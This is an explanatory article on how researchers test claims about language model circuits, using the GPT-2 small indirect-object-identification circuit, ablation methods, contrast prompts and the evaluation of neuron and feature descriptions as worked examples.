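# Testing hypotheses about language model circuits with targeted prompts

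## What a claim about a circuit says

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how the parts of a trained neural network produce its outputs. Researchers look for the parts of a language model responsible for something it does reliably, such as finishing a sentence with the right name. They call the parts they identify, and the connections between them, a circuit. A published circuit is a hypothesis about a mechanism, and researchers test it largely with targeted prompts: sentences that differ in one word, sentences on which the mechanism should fail, or the same task in other wordings.

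The standard example comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which traced how GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, predicts "Mary" as the next word after "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The paper called this task indirect object identification (IOI) and attributed the model's performance on it to 26 attention heads. Other groups have been retesting that result since, and *CircuitKIT* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026), which describes a software library for circuit analysis, still treats IOI as a canonical task.

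### The parts of a language model

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For every token in its vocabulary, it outputs a score, called a logit, for that token coming next. The softmax function converts logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The difference between two tokens' logits determines the ratio of their probabilities. A difference of 1 makes the token with the higher logit about 2.7 times as likely as the other.

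Most circuit work describes the computation between prompt and output using terms from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). At each token position the model keeps a vector called the residual stream. It starts as the token's embedding, a learned vector for that token (GPT-2 adds a second vector for the position). Every later component reads from the stream and adds its output back in, so the stream is a running sum. After the last layer, an unembedding matrix converts the sum into logits. Apart from the effect of a rescaling step called layer normalisation, the components' contributions to the logits simply add up, so a researcher can calculate how much each component raised the logit for "Mary" relative to "John".

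GPT-2 small has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads and one MLP block. Attention heads are the only components that move information between positions. At position $i$, a head outputs

$$h(x)_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j$$

where $x_j$ is the residual stream at position $j$ and the weights $A_{ij}$ sum to one. A large $A_{ij}$ means that the head "attends" from $i$ to $j$. The model computes these weights by matching a query vector from position $i$ against a key vector from each position $j$. The matrices $W_V$ and $W_O$ determine what the head copies and how it writes the result. Where a head attends and what it moves are thus separate facts, and an explanation can be right about one and wrong about the other. Researchers write a head as layer and number, counting from zero, so 9.9 is the tenth head of the tenth layer.

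An MLP block works on one position at a time. Its hidden units are called neurons, and each outputs a single number, its activation. Many neurons fire on inputs that seem unrelated, so much of the field moved from neurons to learned features as the unit of explanation. A feature is a direction in the model's activations that researchers hypothesize represents one concept. They find these directions by training a second network, either a sparse autoencoder, which reconstructs each activation vector from a few entries in a large dictionary, or a transcoder, which uses a few such entries to approximate an MLP block's output from its input.

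Recent work has reopened the choice between neurons and features. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as sparse autoencoder features. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) reported that a separate model, given only a short generated description of a neuron in a Qwen model, could distinguish passages on which the neuron fires from random text with 95% accuracy. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examined what neurons add to the output instead of what activates them, and found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. A claim about "a component" may concern any of these units, and the logic of testing it is much the same.

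### Circuits and ablation

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes a model as a graph whose nodes are attention heads and MLP blocks. An edge runs from one component to a later one that reads its output from the residual stream. A circuit is a subgraph that researchers consider responsible for some behaviour. Wang and colleagues used finer nodes, each a head at a particular token position, and the 26 heads in their circuit account for 1.1% of all head-position pairs.

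To see what a circuit $C$ does by itself, a researcher runs the whole model $M$ on a prompt $x$ and removes the contribution of every node outside $C$, which is called ablation. The resulting logits define $C(x)$, so what the circuit computes depends on the method of ablation.

Zero ablation replaces a component's output with zeros. But zero is an arbitrary value, and later components may rely on the component's average output as a constant offset. Wang and colleagues found the results of zero ablation noisy.

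Mean ablation replaces the component's output with its average over a reference set of prompts. As *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) explains, this deletes only the information that varies across the set, so the choice of set matters a lot. Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences with three unrelated names, where no name repeats. If they had averaged over IOI sentences, the ablation would have kept the information that some name occurs twice, because that is true of every IOI sentence, and this information is half of what is needed to solve the task. They also took a separate average for each sentence frame, so that a given position always had the same grammatical role.

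Resample ablation replaces a component's output with its output on another prompt. This also preserves what the prompts have in common. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) notes that mean ablation inserts one average vector, which may not resemble any output the component ever produces, whereas resample ablation inserts real outputs and averages their effects. Resample ablation is a form of activation patching, the general technique of running a model on one prompt with some activations taken from a run on another.

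### The IOI circuit

Every IOI prompt introduces two names and then repeats one of them as the giver. The repeated name is the subject, S (John), and the right answer is the indirect object, IO (Mary). S1 and S2 are the subject's first and second occurrences, S1+1 is the token after S1 ("went"), and END is the last token of the prompt ("to"). Wang and colleagues generated their sentences from 15 templates with slots for names, places and objects, and used each template with the two names in both orders. Each name, place and object was one token long.

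They scored the model by its logit difference:

$$\text{LD}(x) = \text{logit}(\text{IO}) - \text{logit}(\text{S})$$

Across 100,000 sentences, GPT-2 small's logit difference averaged 3.56, which corresponds to "Mary" being about 35 times as likely as "John", and the model gave the right name the higher score 99.3% of the time. The right name's probability averaged only 49%, with much of the rest going to tokens other than the two names. Logit difference ignores those tokens, so it measures how strongly the model favors one name over the other but not how likely it is to predict a name at all.

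Three steps are enough to solve the task: find the names in the sentence, drop the one that occurs twice, and output the one that remains. Wang and colleagues proposed that seven classes of attention heads carry out these steps.

| Class | Heads | Acts at | Attends mainly to | Proposed role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2.2, 4.11 | S1+1 | S1 | Copies information about the subject onto the next token |
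| Duplicate token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | S2 | S1 | Marks the name as repeated and records where it stood before |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | S2 | S1+1 | Does the same by way of the previous token heads |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | END | S2 | Turns the name movers' attention away from the subject |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | END | IO | Copies the name it attends to into the output |
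| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | END | IO | Lowers the score of the name it attends to |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | END | Varies | Takes over when the name movers are out of action |

The circuit connects the second "John" to the first in two ways. Duplicate token heads at the second "John" attend directly to the first. The other way takes two steps. A previous token head copies "John" onto "went", and an induction head at the second "John" then attends to "went". Induction heads normally help a model continue a repeated sequence, which here would mean predicting "went" again, but in the IOI circuit later heads use their output as a pointer. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) describes the pointer's content as relative position, meaning whether the subject came before or after the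 other name. The S-inhibition heads carry this information from S2 to END, where it changes the name movers' queries. The name movers then attend less to "John" and copy "Mary".

The last two classes in the table, the negative name movers and the backup heads, fit the three-step procedure less neatly. Wang and colleagues could only speculate that the negative name movers hedge against confident mistakes. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026), which reuses the published circuit as a test bed, lists one of them, head 10.7, as a copy-suppression head and credits the label to McDougall and colleagues. The backup heads were a surprise. When Wang and colleagues ablated all three name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads compensated. Four of the eight backup heads behave much like ordinary name movers. The other four differ from one another, and one of them attends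 to the subject and copies it.

The explanation also covers only attention heads, and Wang and colleagues left every MLP block running. Ablating the first MLP block reversed the model's preference. Ablating all the later ones together also reversed it (the logit difference went to −1.1), though ablating any single later block had little effect. The circuit describes how names and positions move through a model whose MLP blocks work as usual.

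Retests have also examined how many of a circuit's parts are necessary. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) found that the IOI circuit reproduces the model's behaviour better than random circuits 90% of the full model's size, but also that about 20% of its edges can be removed. In *The price of knowing how a network computes* (2026), He, Wu and colleagues replaced the outputs of a few heads, only at the last token, with outputs from a prompt that had the other answer, and counted how often the model's answer switched. In GPT-2 small, replacing three heads was enough to switch it more than 90% of the time. This is consistent with a circuit of 26 heads, since the others may supply what those three need. In each of five models with the same architecture but different random seeds, two heads were enough. All six models solve the task with 98.9 to 99.8% accuracy, so similar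 accuracy on IOI does not imply the same circuit.

### Four claims that need different tests

"GPT-2 small does IOI with this circuit" bundles several claims together, and evidence for one often passes as evidence for another.

The most modest claim about a circuit is that a component responds to X. For example, the claim that duplicate token heads respond to repeated tokens would be weakened if such a head ignored a repeated token, or responded just as strongly when nothing repeated. Wang and colleagues tested this on sequences of random tokens. Heads 0.1 and 3.0 passed. Head 0.10 did not stand out, but on ordinary web text it attended to a repeated token's earlier occurrence when the token was a name. The claim is therefore too broad for head 0.10, whose behavior is consistent with the narrower claim that it responds to repeated names.

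Even if a head attends to the right name, it is a further claim that the head does Y with that name, for instance that 9.9 copies it into the answer. This claim would fail if replacing 9.9's direct contribution to the logits with its contribution on a sentence about other people left Mary's lead over John intact. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (Xu, 2026) reports such a failure in a larger model, Pythia 1B. Ablating the five heads whose attention looked most like a name mover's raised accuracy by 7 percentage points, while ablating random heads in the same layers changed it by 2.7 points on average, with a standard deviation of 4.0. By that test, the heads accompany the behaviour without causing it. But when Xu ablated them together with the heads that looked like S-inhibition heads, accuracy dropped from 90% to 38% and the model came to favour the subject. Ablating a component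 alone can miss its role if another route compensates, so the first result is weaker evidence than it seems that the five heads play no role.

A claim about a whole set of components is that together they account for the behaviour. The plainest refutation would be to ablate everything outside the 26 heads except the MLP blocks and find that the model no longer favours "Mary". Wang and colleagues found that the circuit kept 87% of the logit difference. "Account for" can also mean something stronger, either that the set contains everything the model uses or that it contains nothing superfluous, and a set can meet one of these standards without meeting the other. Some claims also take much more work to establish than others. He and colleagues observe that a single example is enough to show that "some set of at most three heads suffices", whereas showing that "no smaller set suffices" requires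 ruling out every smaller set. In their audits of seven newer models, ruling out all single heads took about a thousand interventions per model and ruling out all pairs took 100,000 to 300,000. A circuit that passes its tests is not necessarily the only one that would. When Bayat Makou and colleagues repeatedly extracted circuits for a simple copying task, they got structurally different graphs that did the same job.

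The broadest claim is that the account holds for all prompts of the task. It would be refuted by one ordinary wording of IOI on which GPT-2 small still answers "Mary" but the circuit alone does not. Fifteen templates cannot establish it, and Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) stress in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that patching results imply nothing about prompts outside the distribution that produced them. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, traced a separate circuit for each IOI prompt and found that GPT-2's circuits fall into clusters that depend heavily on the order of the names, with heads receiving different signals in different clusters. The same list of heads could still hold for every prompt, but a single account of the signals between them looks doubtful.

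### Contrast prompts and adversarial prompts

Most of these tests use contrast prompts, which are pairs or sets of prompts that differ in the property under test and as little as possible otherwise. To test for the property "a name is repeated", one can compare the original sentence with "When Mary and John went to the store, Alice gave a drink to". The two sentences have the same length, grammar and first two names, but only the original repeats a name. If head 3.0 responds to repetition, its attention to the first "John" should be strong in the original and weak in the other sentence. When researchers patch activations between the two, they call the sentence that shows the behaviour the clean prompt and the other the corrupted prompt. The comparison gives information only about the difference between the prompts, so it would miss a component that responds to the sentence being about giving,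 which behaves the same on both.

An adversarial prompt is chosen because the hypothesis, the circuit or the model is likely to fail on it. If GPT-2 small finds the answer by discarding the repeated name, then repeating both names should cause errors. Wang and colleagues inserted sentences such as "Mary had a good day" between the two clauses, and the model then ranked the wrong name above the right one 23% of the time. These errors support the hypothesis because it predicts them. If the model had kept answering "Mary" as reliably as before, it could not have been relying on duplicate detection alone.

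## Finding which components respond to a token or pattern

Before writing contrast prompts for a component, a researcher needs a guess about what the component responds to. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads and 36,864 MLP neurons, too many to study one by one for every task, so researchers narrow the search with procedures that take little compute. Most of these only record activations, so they can show that a component responds to a pattern but not whether the model uses that response.

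### Text that activates a component most

To find what a neuron or learned feature responds to, researchers usually start by running a large body of text through the model, recording the unit's activation at every token, and reading the passages with the highest values. If the top twenty passages all contain a year, the first hypothesis is that the unit responds to years. Bau Lab's course page *Neuron Interpretation* traces the idea of looking for a unit's strongest inputs to a 2009 paper by Dumitru Erhan.

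Researchers now often use language models to describe what a component responds to. Feldhus and Kopf (2025) survey these methods in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*. Many build on work by Bills and colleagues (2023), in which GPT-4 described each neuron in GPT-2 XL after reading passages that strongly activated it. A language model then used only the description to predict the neuron's activation on each token of a text. The description's score was the correlation between predicted and actual activations. Only 1,000 of 307,200 neurons scored 0.8 or more. A low score can result from a poor description or from poor predictions based on a good one.

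*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) is the best-known warning about top examples. It compares the top sentences for one neuron of BERT, a Google language model, in several collections of text. Among Quora questions, the top sentences were about the meaning of songs. Among Wikipedia passages, they were about events and began with a date. In novels, they were about people taking things out of a pocket, coat or briefcase. Anyone who used only one collection would have reached a clear but wrong conclusion about the neuron.

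Bolukbasi and colleagues then checked how common this was. Two annotators read sets of ten sentences without knowing which sets were a neuron's top examples and which were random. Both found a pattern in 80% of the neuron sets but only 14% of the random ones, so they weren't just imagining patterns. But each neuron had an average of 2.5 different patterns across four collections. Both annotators also found patterns in 82% of the sets for random directions in BERT's activations, about as often as for neurons.

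The paper explains this by the geometry of the model's activation space. Sentences from one collection occupy their own region of the space, and similar sentences lie close together within it. The sentences furthest along any direction are therefore likely to be near each other and share a theme, whether or not the model uses that direction. However, the paper's "neurons" were coordinates of BERT's final vector for a whole sentence, not hidden units of an MLP block. An MLP neuron applies its own nonlinear function, which makes it more likely than a random direction to be a meaningful unit, so the result may be weaker for MLP neurons.

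The paper advised testing on several datasets. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) did something similar for neurons that predict a particular next token. Its top prompts for each neuron came from at least two of the collections that make up the Pile, a large and varied text dataset.

That precaution doesn't address the rest of the activation range. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, 2026) describes a neuron that activates strongly on the Titanic and more weakly on voyages in general and steam engines. This matters only to the extent that the model relies on weak activations, and it may not rely on them much. When Tigges and colleagues zeroed the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in a Qwen model on each run, its loss rose by only 2.9%.

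A search for strong activations has to include strongly negative ones. Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct whose negative activations add the token "John" to the output in two unrelated contexts, the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated description of when the neuron activates does not mention John.

### Attention patterns

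To study attention heads, researchers usually begin by plotting the weights $A_{ij}$ for a few prompts to see where each position attends. In the IOI circuit, some patterns are easy to read. Wang and colleagues found that the name movers, at the last token, put an average weight of 0.59 on the correct name, and that the S-inhibition heads put 0.51 on the second "John". Other patterns are less clear. Head 5.8, one of the induction heads, attends more to "went" than to any other token except the first one in the prompt, but the weight is below 0.1.

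A large attention weight does not show that the token matters, because the vector $W_O W_V x_j$ that it multiplies may be small or later components may not use it. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) reviews the decade-old practice of treating attention as an explanation and the evidence against it.

Early studies found attention heads in BERT with recognisable grammatical roles, such as linking "baked" to its object "cake". But in 2019 Jain and Wallace showed that very different attention weights could produce the same prediction, and Serrano and Smith found that removing highly attended tokens often changed little. Voita and colleagues found that heads attending strongly to neighbouring tokens were among the least important when ablated. Kadem and Zheng conclude that attention patterns are good for generating hypotheses, but that only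 intervention can confirm them.

Wang and colleagues compared how much each name mover head attends to a name with how far the head's output points towards that name's logit. Over 500 samples, the correlation was above 0.81.

### Repeated random tokens

An attention pattern on an ordinary sentence usually has several possible explanations. If a head at the second "John" attends to the first, it may attend to identical tokens, to names, or to the subject of the previous clause. Synthetic prompts can separate these possibilities. A sequence of random tokens has no grammar or meaning, so if a researcher repeats one and the head still attends to the earlier copy, names and clauses cannot be the reason.

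Wang and colleagues drew 100 tokens at random from GPT-2's vocabulary and repeated the block once, which gives 200 tokens $T_1, \dots, T_{200}$. Two scores summarise a head's attention from the second copy to the first:

$$\text{duplicate score} = \frac{1}{100}\sum_{i=101}^{200} A_{i,\,i-100} \qquad \text{induction score} = \frac{1}{100}\sum_{i=101}^{200} A_{i,\,i-99}$$

The duplicate score is the average attention to the same token's earlier occurrence, and the induction score is the average attention to the token right after that occurrence. In the sequence "lamp seven river lamp seven river", a duplicate token head at the second "lamp" attends to the first "lamp", while an induction head attends to the first "seven". A head that spread its attention evenly would score below 0.01 on both. A third score, the average attention from each token to the one before it ($A_{i,i-1}$), identifies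 previous token heads.

Activation patching had already shown which heads supply the S-inhibition heads with information, and attention patterns on IOI sentences had split these heads into two groups, one attending to the first "John" and the other to "went". The random sequences tested what each group was doing. Heads 0.1 and 3.0 had two of the three highest duplicate scores in the model, and 5.5 and 6.9 had two of the five highest induction scores. Heads 2.2 and 4.11 had the two highest previous token scores. An induction head should also raise the logit of the token it attends to, and 5.5 and 6.9 were among the 20 heads that contributed most to predicting the next token in the repeated block.

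The test can miss heads that respond to a narrower set of tokens, as it missed head 0.10, which responds to repeated names. It can also pick out the wrong heads, because every copy stood exactly 100 tokens after the original. A head that always attended 100 tokens back would get a perfect duplicate score without comparing any tokens. Using blocks of different lengths would rule that out. The duplicate score also does not measure what a head writes. Wang and colleagues say they did not have time to check whether the duplicate token heads' query and key weights match identical tokens, or whether their output weights copy position.

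### The copy score

The name movers raised a different question, namely whether they would copy any name they attended to. Wang and colleagues answered it mostly from the weights. They took the residual stream $x$ at a name's position, after the first MLP block, and calculated what the head would contribute to the logits if it attended to that position alone:

$$\text{logits} = W_U\, \text{LN}(W_O W_V\, x)$$

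Here $W_U$ is the unembedding matrix and LN is the final layer normalisation. The copy score is the share of 1,000 samples in which the name's logit was among the five highest. All three name movers scored above 95%, against less than 20% for an average head. For the negative name movers, the researchers flipped the sign of $W_O W_V$ and repeated the test. These heads scored 98%, compared with 12% for an average head, so they lower the logits of the names they attend to about as consistently as the name movers raise them.

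The copy score does not depend on where a head attends in real sentences, so it complements attention patterns. A high score alone is weak evidence that a head takes part in IOI, because a head that would copy any name it attended to might never attend to one.

### Ranking components with contrast sets

To find which components respond to a property, a researcher can collect one set of prompts with the property and a matched set without it, measure every component on both sets, and rank the components by how much their responses differ between the two. *How Relations Impose Embedding-Space Structure* (2026) does this for the 16,000 features of a sparse autoencoder, subtracting each feature's mean activation on negative examples from its mean on positive ones.

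A raw difference favours components whose activations are large or erratic. Cohen's $d$ corrects for this by dividing by the spread within the sets:

$$d = \frac{\bar{a}_{+} - \bar{a}_{-}}{s}, \qquad s = \sqrt{\frac{(n_{+}-1)\,s_{+}^2 + (n_{-}-1)\,s_{-}^2}{n_{+}+n_{-}-2}}$$

where $\bar{a}_{+}$ and $\bar{a}_{-}$ are the mean activations on the two sets, $s_{+}$ and $s_{-}$ the standard deviations, and $n_{+}$ and $n_{-}$ the numbers of prompts. Suppose a feature's activations are 4, 6 and 8 on three prompts with the property and 1, 3 and 5 on three without it. The means are 6 and 3, both standard deviations are 2, and $d = 3/2 = 1.5$. By convention 0.5 is a medium effect and 0.8 a large one. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) used $d$ to pick 100 candidate features at a time, with average values between 0.675 and 1.043.

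ROC-AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, depends only on the order of the activations. It equals the probability that a random prompt with the property activates the component more than a random prompt without it, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. In the example, eight of the nine possible pairs are in the right order, so the ROC-AUC is 0.89. If the 8 were 80, the difference in means would rise from 3 to 27 and $d$ would fall to 0.88, but the ROC-AUC would still be 0.89. Also using ROC-AUC therefore helps keep a few extreme activations from deciding how components are ranked.

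Both measures give low scores to features that rarely fire, even if they fire only when the property is present. Suppose a feature has an activation of 10 on five of 100 positive prompts and zero on all other prompts in both sets. Its $d$ is about 0.3 and its ROC-AUC is only 0.525. Comparing how often the feature fires on each set would show that it fires on 5% of positive prompts and no negative ones.

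A high rank can also be luck. With 16,000 features and ten prompts per set, the best feature would typically reach a $d$ of about 2 even if none responded to the property, assuming roughly normal and independent activations. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) compares this kind of error to a 2009 brain-imaging study in which researchers showed a dead salmon pictures of people in social situations. Because the standard analysis did not correct for the number of comparisons, it found brain regions that appeared to predict the emotions in the pictures. The simplest protection is to retest the top-ranked features on new prompts that were not used in the ranking.

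Testing a component on fresh prompts does not help if they share a design flaw with the prompts used to find it. Replacing the second "John" with "Alice" in the IOI sentence removes the repetition, but it also raises the number of people from two to three, so a component that tracks the number of people would perfectly separate the original prompts from the altered ones. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) controls for this sort of problem in its prompts about subject-verb agreement. For example, "The key near the cabinet" calls for "is". Changing the subject to "keys" changes the correct verb, whereas changing the other noun to "cabinets" adds a plural without changing the verb. A feature that merely detects plurals responds to both changes. The paper's 32,000 prompts keep corresponding words at the same positions, and it uses separate templates and words for selecting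 and testing features.

Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, asked whether a model needs the units that a contrast selects. A contrast localizer is a neuroscience method that finds brain areas by subtracting activity in a control task from activity in the task of interest. Earlier work had used it to find units in language models whose removal damaged performance on linguistic tasks. Jamaa and colleagues applied it to theory of mind, the ability to reason about what others believe, and to mathematics. For theory of mind, they compared ten stories about false beliefs with ten about photographs that no longer match the world. For mathematics, they compared hard arithmetic with easy arithmetic.

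One study set the top 1% of units to zero in 11 language models and five vision-language models and measured accuracy on standard benchmarks, then repeated this with the bottom 1% and with random units as controls. Removing the top units did no more damage than removing the control units on any benchmark. On MATH, a set of mathematics problems, removing the bottom units did significantly more damage. On all three theory-of-mind benchmarks, removing the units from the mathematics contrast did more damage than removing those from the theory-of-mind contrast.

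This is a bad result for the method, though some of it may come from the setup. With only ten stories per set, chance could have strongly affected the result. The units were outputs of whole transformer blocks, which can be negative, so the "bottom" units may have been strongly active in the other direction. Setting them to zero would then be a large disturbance. The arithmetic contrast used only addition and subtraction, which are very different from the algebra and geometry in the benchmarks. A one-word contrast for a narrow task may well work better, but a researcher would have to test that by intervening on the selected components.

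### Neurons or learned features

Rankings and top examples work for both neurons and learned features, so researchers have to choose which to examine. In 2023, learned features seemed the clear choice. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) argued in *Towards Monosemanticity* that the neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding, and they turned to learned features instead. Cammarata recounts that the median neuron in their small model scored 0 out of 14, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about it.

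Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, now thinks the field gave up on neurons too early. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B that counted each neuron's positive and negative activations separately, about 90% had one main function, 7% had two related functions, and 2 to 4% remained unexplained. These figures depend on how many weak activations are included and what counts as one function. Cammarata thinks neurons seem muddled because they start from a simple pattern and extend to related ones during training. For example, one neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". If this is typical, a neuron can have an understandable function and still fail a test built around any single string.

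Part of the disagreement is about how many neurons a researcher would have to read. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need on each token to keep the rise in loss within 2.9%. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number, from about 14,000 per token in the smallest Gemma 3 model to about 286,000 in the largest. The post did not test the 90% figure, so these results don't contradict it, but they do mean that a full explanation of one prediction could involve a great many legible parts.

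Neurons have a practical advantage over learned features for claims about a single component. They are part of the model, whereas a feature also depends on how someone trained the autoencoder. Méloux and colleagues note that sparse autoencoders can yield plausible-looking explanations even for networks with random weights. A neuron also has a fixed output vector, which it adds to the residual stream scaled by its activation, so researchers can examine its output as well as what activates it. Shone and Dunlap found that this output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. They also found that researchers usually have to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, so a single neuron may be too small a unit for some claims.

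Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, used individual neurons to detect harmful text. They chose the neurons by reading the passages that activated them most, their descriptions and their outputs. The neurons generally did better than keyword search, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

Descriptions of neurons have improved a lot since the GPT-2 XL results. In the study by Tigges and colleagues, a language model given only a neuron's description could write text that activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. The study's 95% accuracy at predicting whether a neuron fires is a weaker result than it sounds, because the comparison was with random text. For example, one neuron responds to Colorado and, rarely, to tornadoes. A description that mentioned only Colorado would still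 do well against random passages, since hardly any of them are about tornadoes.

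## Trying to refute a claim about one component

A random sample of text seldom includes a counterexample to a claim about a component, so researchers have to find or write one. The claim that a neuron detects Colorado, for example, could be refuted by a false positive, which is a prompt that activates the neuron but has nothing to do with Colorado, such as a report of a tornado in Kansas. It could also be refuted by a false negative, which is a prompt about Colorado that leaves the neuron inactive. A sentence that mentions Denver but not Colorado and leaves the neuron inactive is a false negative if "Colorado" meant the place, but not if it meant the word. Researchers have to decide what the claim covers before they look at activations, or they can explain away any failure.

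### Precision and recall

Suppose a component that supposedly detects X fires on 60 of 100 prompts with X and on 20 of 100 prompts without it. Then

$$\text{recall} = \frac{60}{100} = 0.60 \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{60}{60 + 20} = 0.75$$

Recall is the share of prompts with X on which the component fires, so false negatives lower it. Precision is the share of the component's firings that occur on prompts with X, so false positives lower it. The F1 score, the harmonic mean of the two, is 0.67 here.

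Precision also depends on how many prompts of each kind the researcher included. If a share $\pi$ of the test prompts have X, and the component fires on a share $r$ of those and a share $f$ of the others, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{r\pi}{r\pi + f(1-\pi)}$$

With recall $r = 0.6$ and false positive rate $f = 0.2$, precision is 0.75 on a balanced test set. If only one prompt in a hundred has X, as might happen in ordinary text, precision drops to 0.03, even though the component behaves the same way and recall is still 0.6. Reporting $r$ and $f$ separately is therefore more informative than reporting precision alone. It also helps to say how the prompts without X were chosen, since near misses usually produce more false positives than random text.

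*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) uses a toy example to show why neither precision nor recall is enough alone. A neuron fires on pets, and the six test images show two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The claim that it detects dogs gets a recall of 1, because it fires on both dogs, but a precision of 0.67, because it also fires on the cat. The claim that it detects animals gets a precision of 1 but a recall of 0.5. Of the three claims, only the claim that it detects pets scores 1 on both.

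The paper then tested 18 metrics by deleting half of a concept's labels or by adding extra ones. Either change should lower the score of a correct description. Five metrics passed, including F1 and correlation. ROC-AUC and the raw difference in mean activation, both common ways to rank components, failed. If the concept is rare, deleting half of its labels moves those prompts into a much larger group and hardly changes that group, so ROC-AUC barely moves. Such metrics can still produce a shortlist, but they are poor evidence that a description is neither too narrow nor too broad.

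Researchers differ on which number they call precision and which they call recall. Oikarinen and colleagues treat the description as a prediction of when the neuron fires. This swaps the two terms, so the component above would have a precision of 0.60 and a recall of 0.75, with the same F1.

### GPT-4's descriptions of neurons

Huang, Geiger and colleagues gave an early statement of this test in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023). They applied it to 300 descriptions that GPT-4 had written for neurons in GPT-2 XL, chosen at random from those that had scored at least 0.8 in the original study.

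In what they call the observational mode, a description is correct if the neuron's activation is above zero on every string that fits it and on no others. To look for false negatives, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit each description and put each into a sentence. To look for false positives, they searched a large corpus for strings that activated the neuron and had GPT-3.5 judge whether each one fit. They checked the results by hand, found over 95% of the sentences valid, and removed the bad and ambiguous ones.

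The neurons fired on 64% of the strings that fit their descriptions (recall), and 50% of the strings that activated them fit the descriptions (precision). The paper swaps the two terms. F1 averaged 0.56, compared with zero for descriptions paired with random neurons. A neuron described as responding to days of the week fired on "Wednesday" in one sentence but not on "Thursday" in another. A neuron for "color-related words" did not fire on "magenta" but fired in a sentence about a woman opening a bakery.

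These descriptions were supposed to be the best available. Huang and colleagues attribute the gap to the original study's scoring, which used ten passages per neuron, five with the highest activations and five chosen at random. If a neuron fires only on "2000" but its description reads "years 2000 and 2001", half of what the description covers is wrong. But if one passage in 10,000 contains "2001", the chance that any of the five random passages does is about 0.05%, so the description would almost always get a perfect score. Testing the neuron on strings sampled from those the description covers reveals the error immediately.

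The test may make the neurons look somewhat worse than they are, for two reasons. It counts any activation above zero as firing, including weak ones that the model may not rely on. It also requires a definite answer about whether a string fits a description, which many descriptions don't provide. For example, "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods" leaves it unclear whether a question mark counts. More than 30% of GPT-4's descriptions contain the phrase "related to". Huang and colleagues conclude that a formal language, such as a programming language, might be better for writing explanations.

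A neuron's activations can also match its description perfectly even if the model doesn't use the neuron. The paper's intervention mode tests for this. For example, given "The year after 2023 is", the model answers 2024. The researcher then replaces one neuron's activation with its value on "The year after 2000 is". If the neuron carries the year, the answer should change to 2001.

Huang and colleagues found no task on which swapping a single neuron changed the answer as predicted, so they swapped groups. They chose neurons whose descriptions concerned numbers, verbs, times or places, and used tasks such as converting miles to kilometres or naming a country's capital. For each task they ranked the neurons by GPT-4's score for the relevant description, by how closely their activations tracked the relevant tokens, or at random. They then swapped the top few percent and counted how often the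 answer changed as predicted. GPT-4's ranking did about as well as the random one on most tasks, except those involving numbers. The ranking by activation did far better. In the first layer, swapping the top 20% of neurons by that ranking produced 80% of the effect of swapping them all.

So the concepts were in the neurons, but GPT-4's descriptions mostly identified the wrong ones. The failure of single neurons is weaker evidence against the descriptions, since hundreds of neurons may together represent a year. The error rates also come from an early generation of descriptions.

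### Learned features that miss their own concept

A false negative for a learned feature may mean that the description is wrong or that the autoencoder learned a feature that covers only part of its concept. To separate these causes, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, tested features without using their descriptions. They showed GPT-4.1-mini 15 passages that activate a feature, had it write ten new texts of the same kind, and counted how many activated the feature.

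In a million-feature autoencoder for Gemma 2 2B, 1,347 of the features tested looked highly interpretable by the usual automated score. Most of these did well, but 82 (6%) fired on half of the new texts or fewer, including 23 that fired on a fifth or fewer. People who did not know where the texts came from rated 79% of the texts that failed to activate a feature as indistinguishable from passages that activate it. They said the same of 83% of passages that did activate it, so poorly generated texts cannot explain much of the result.

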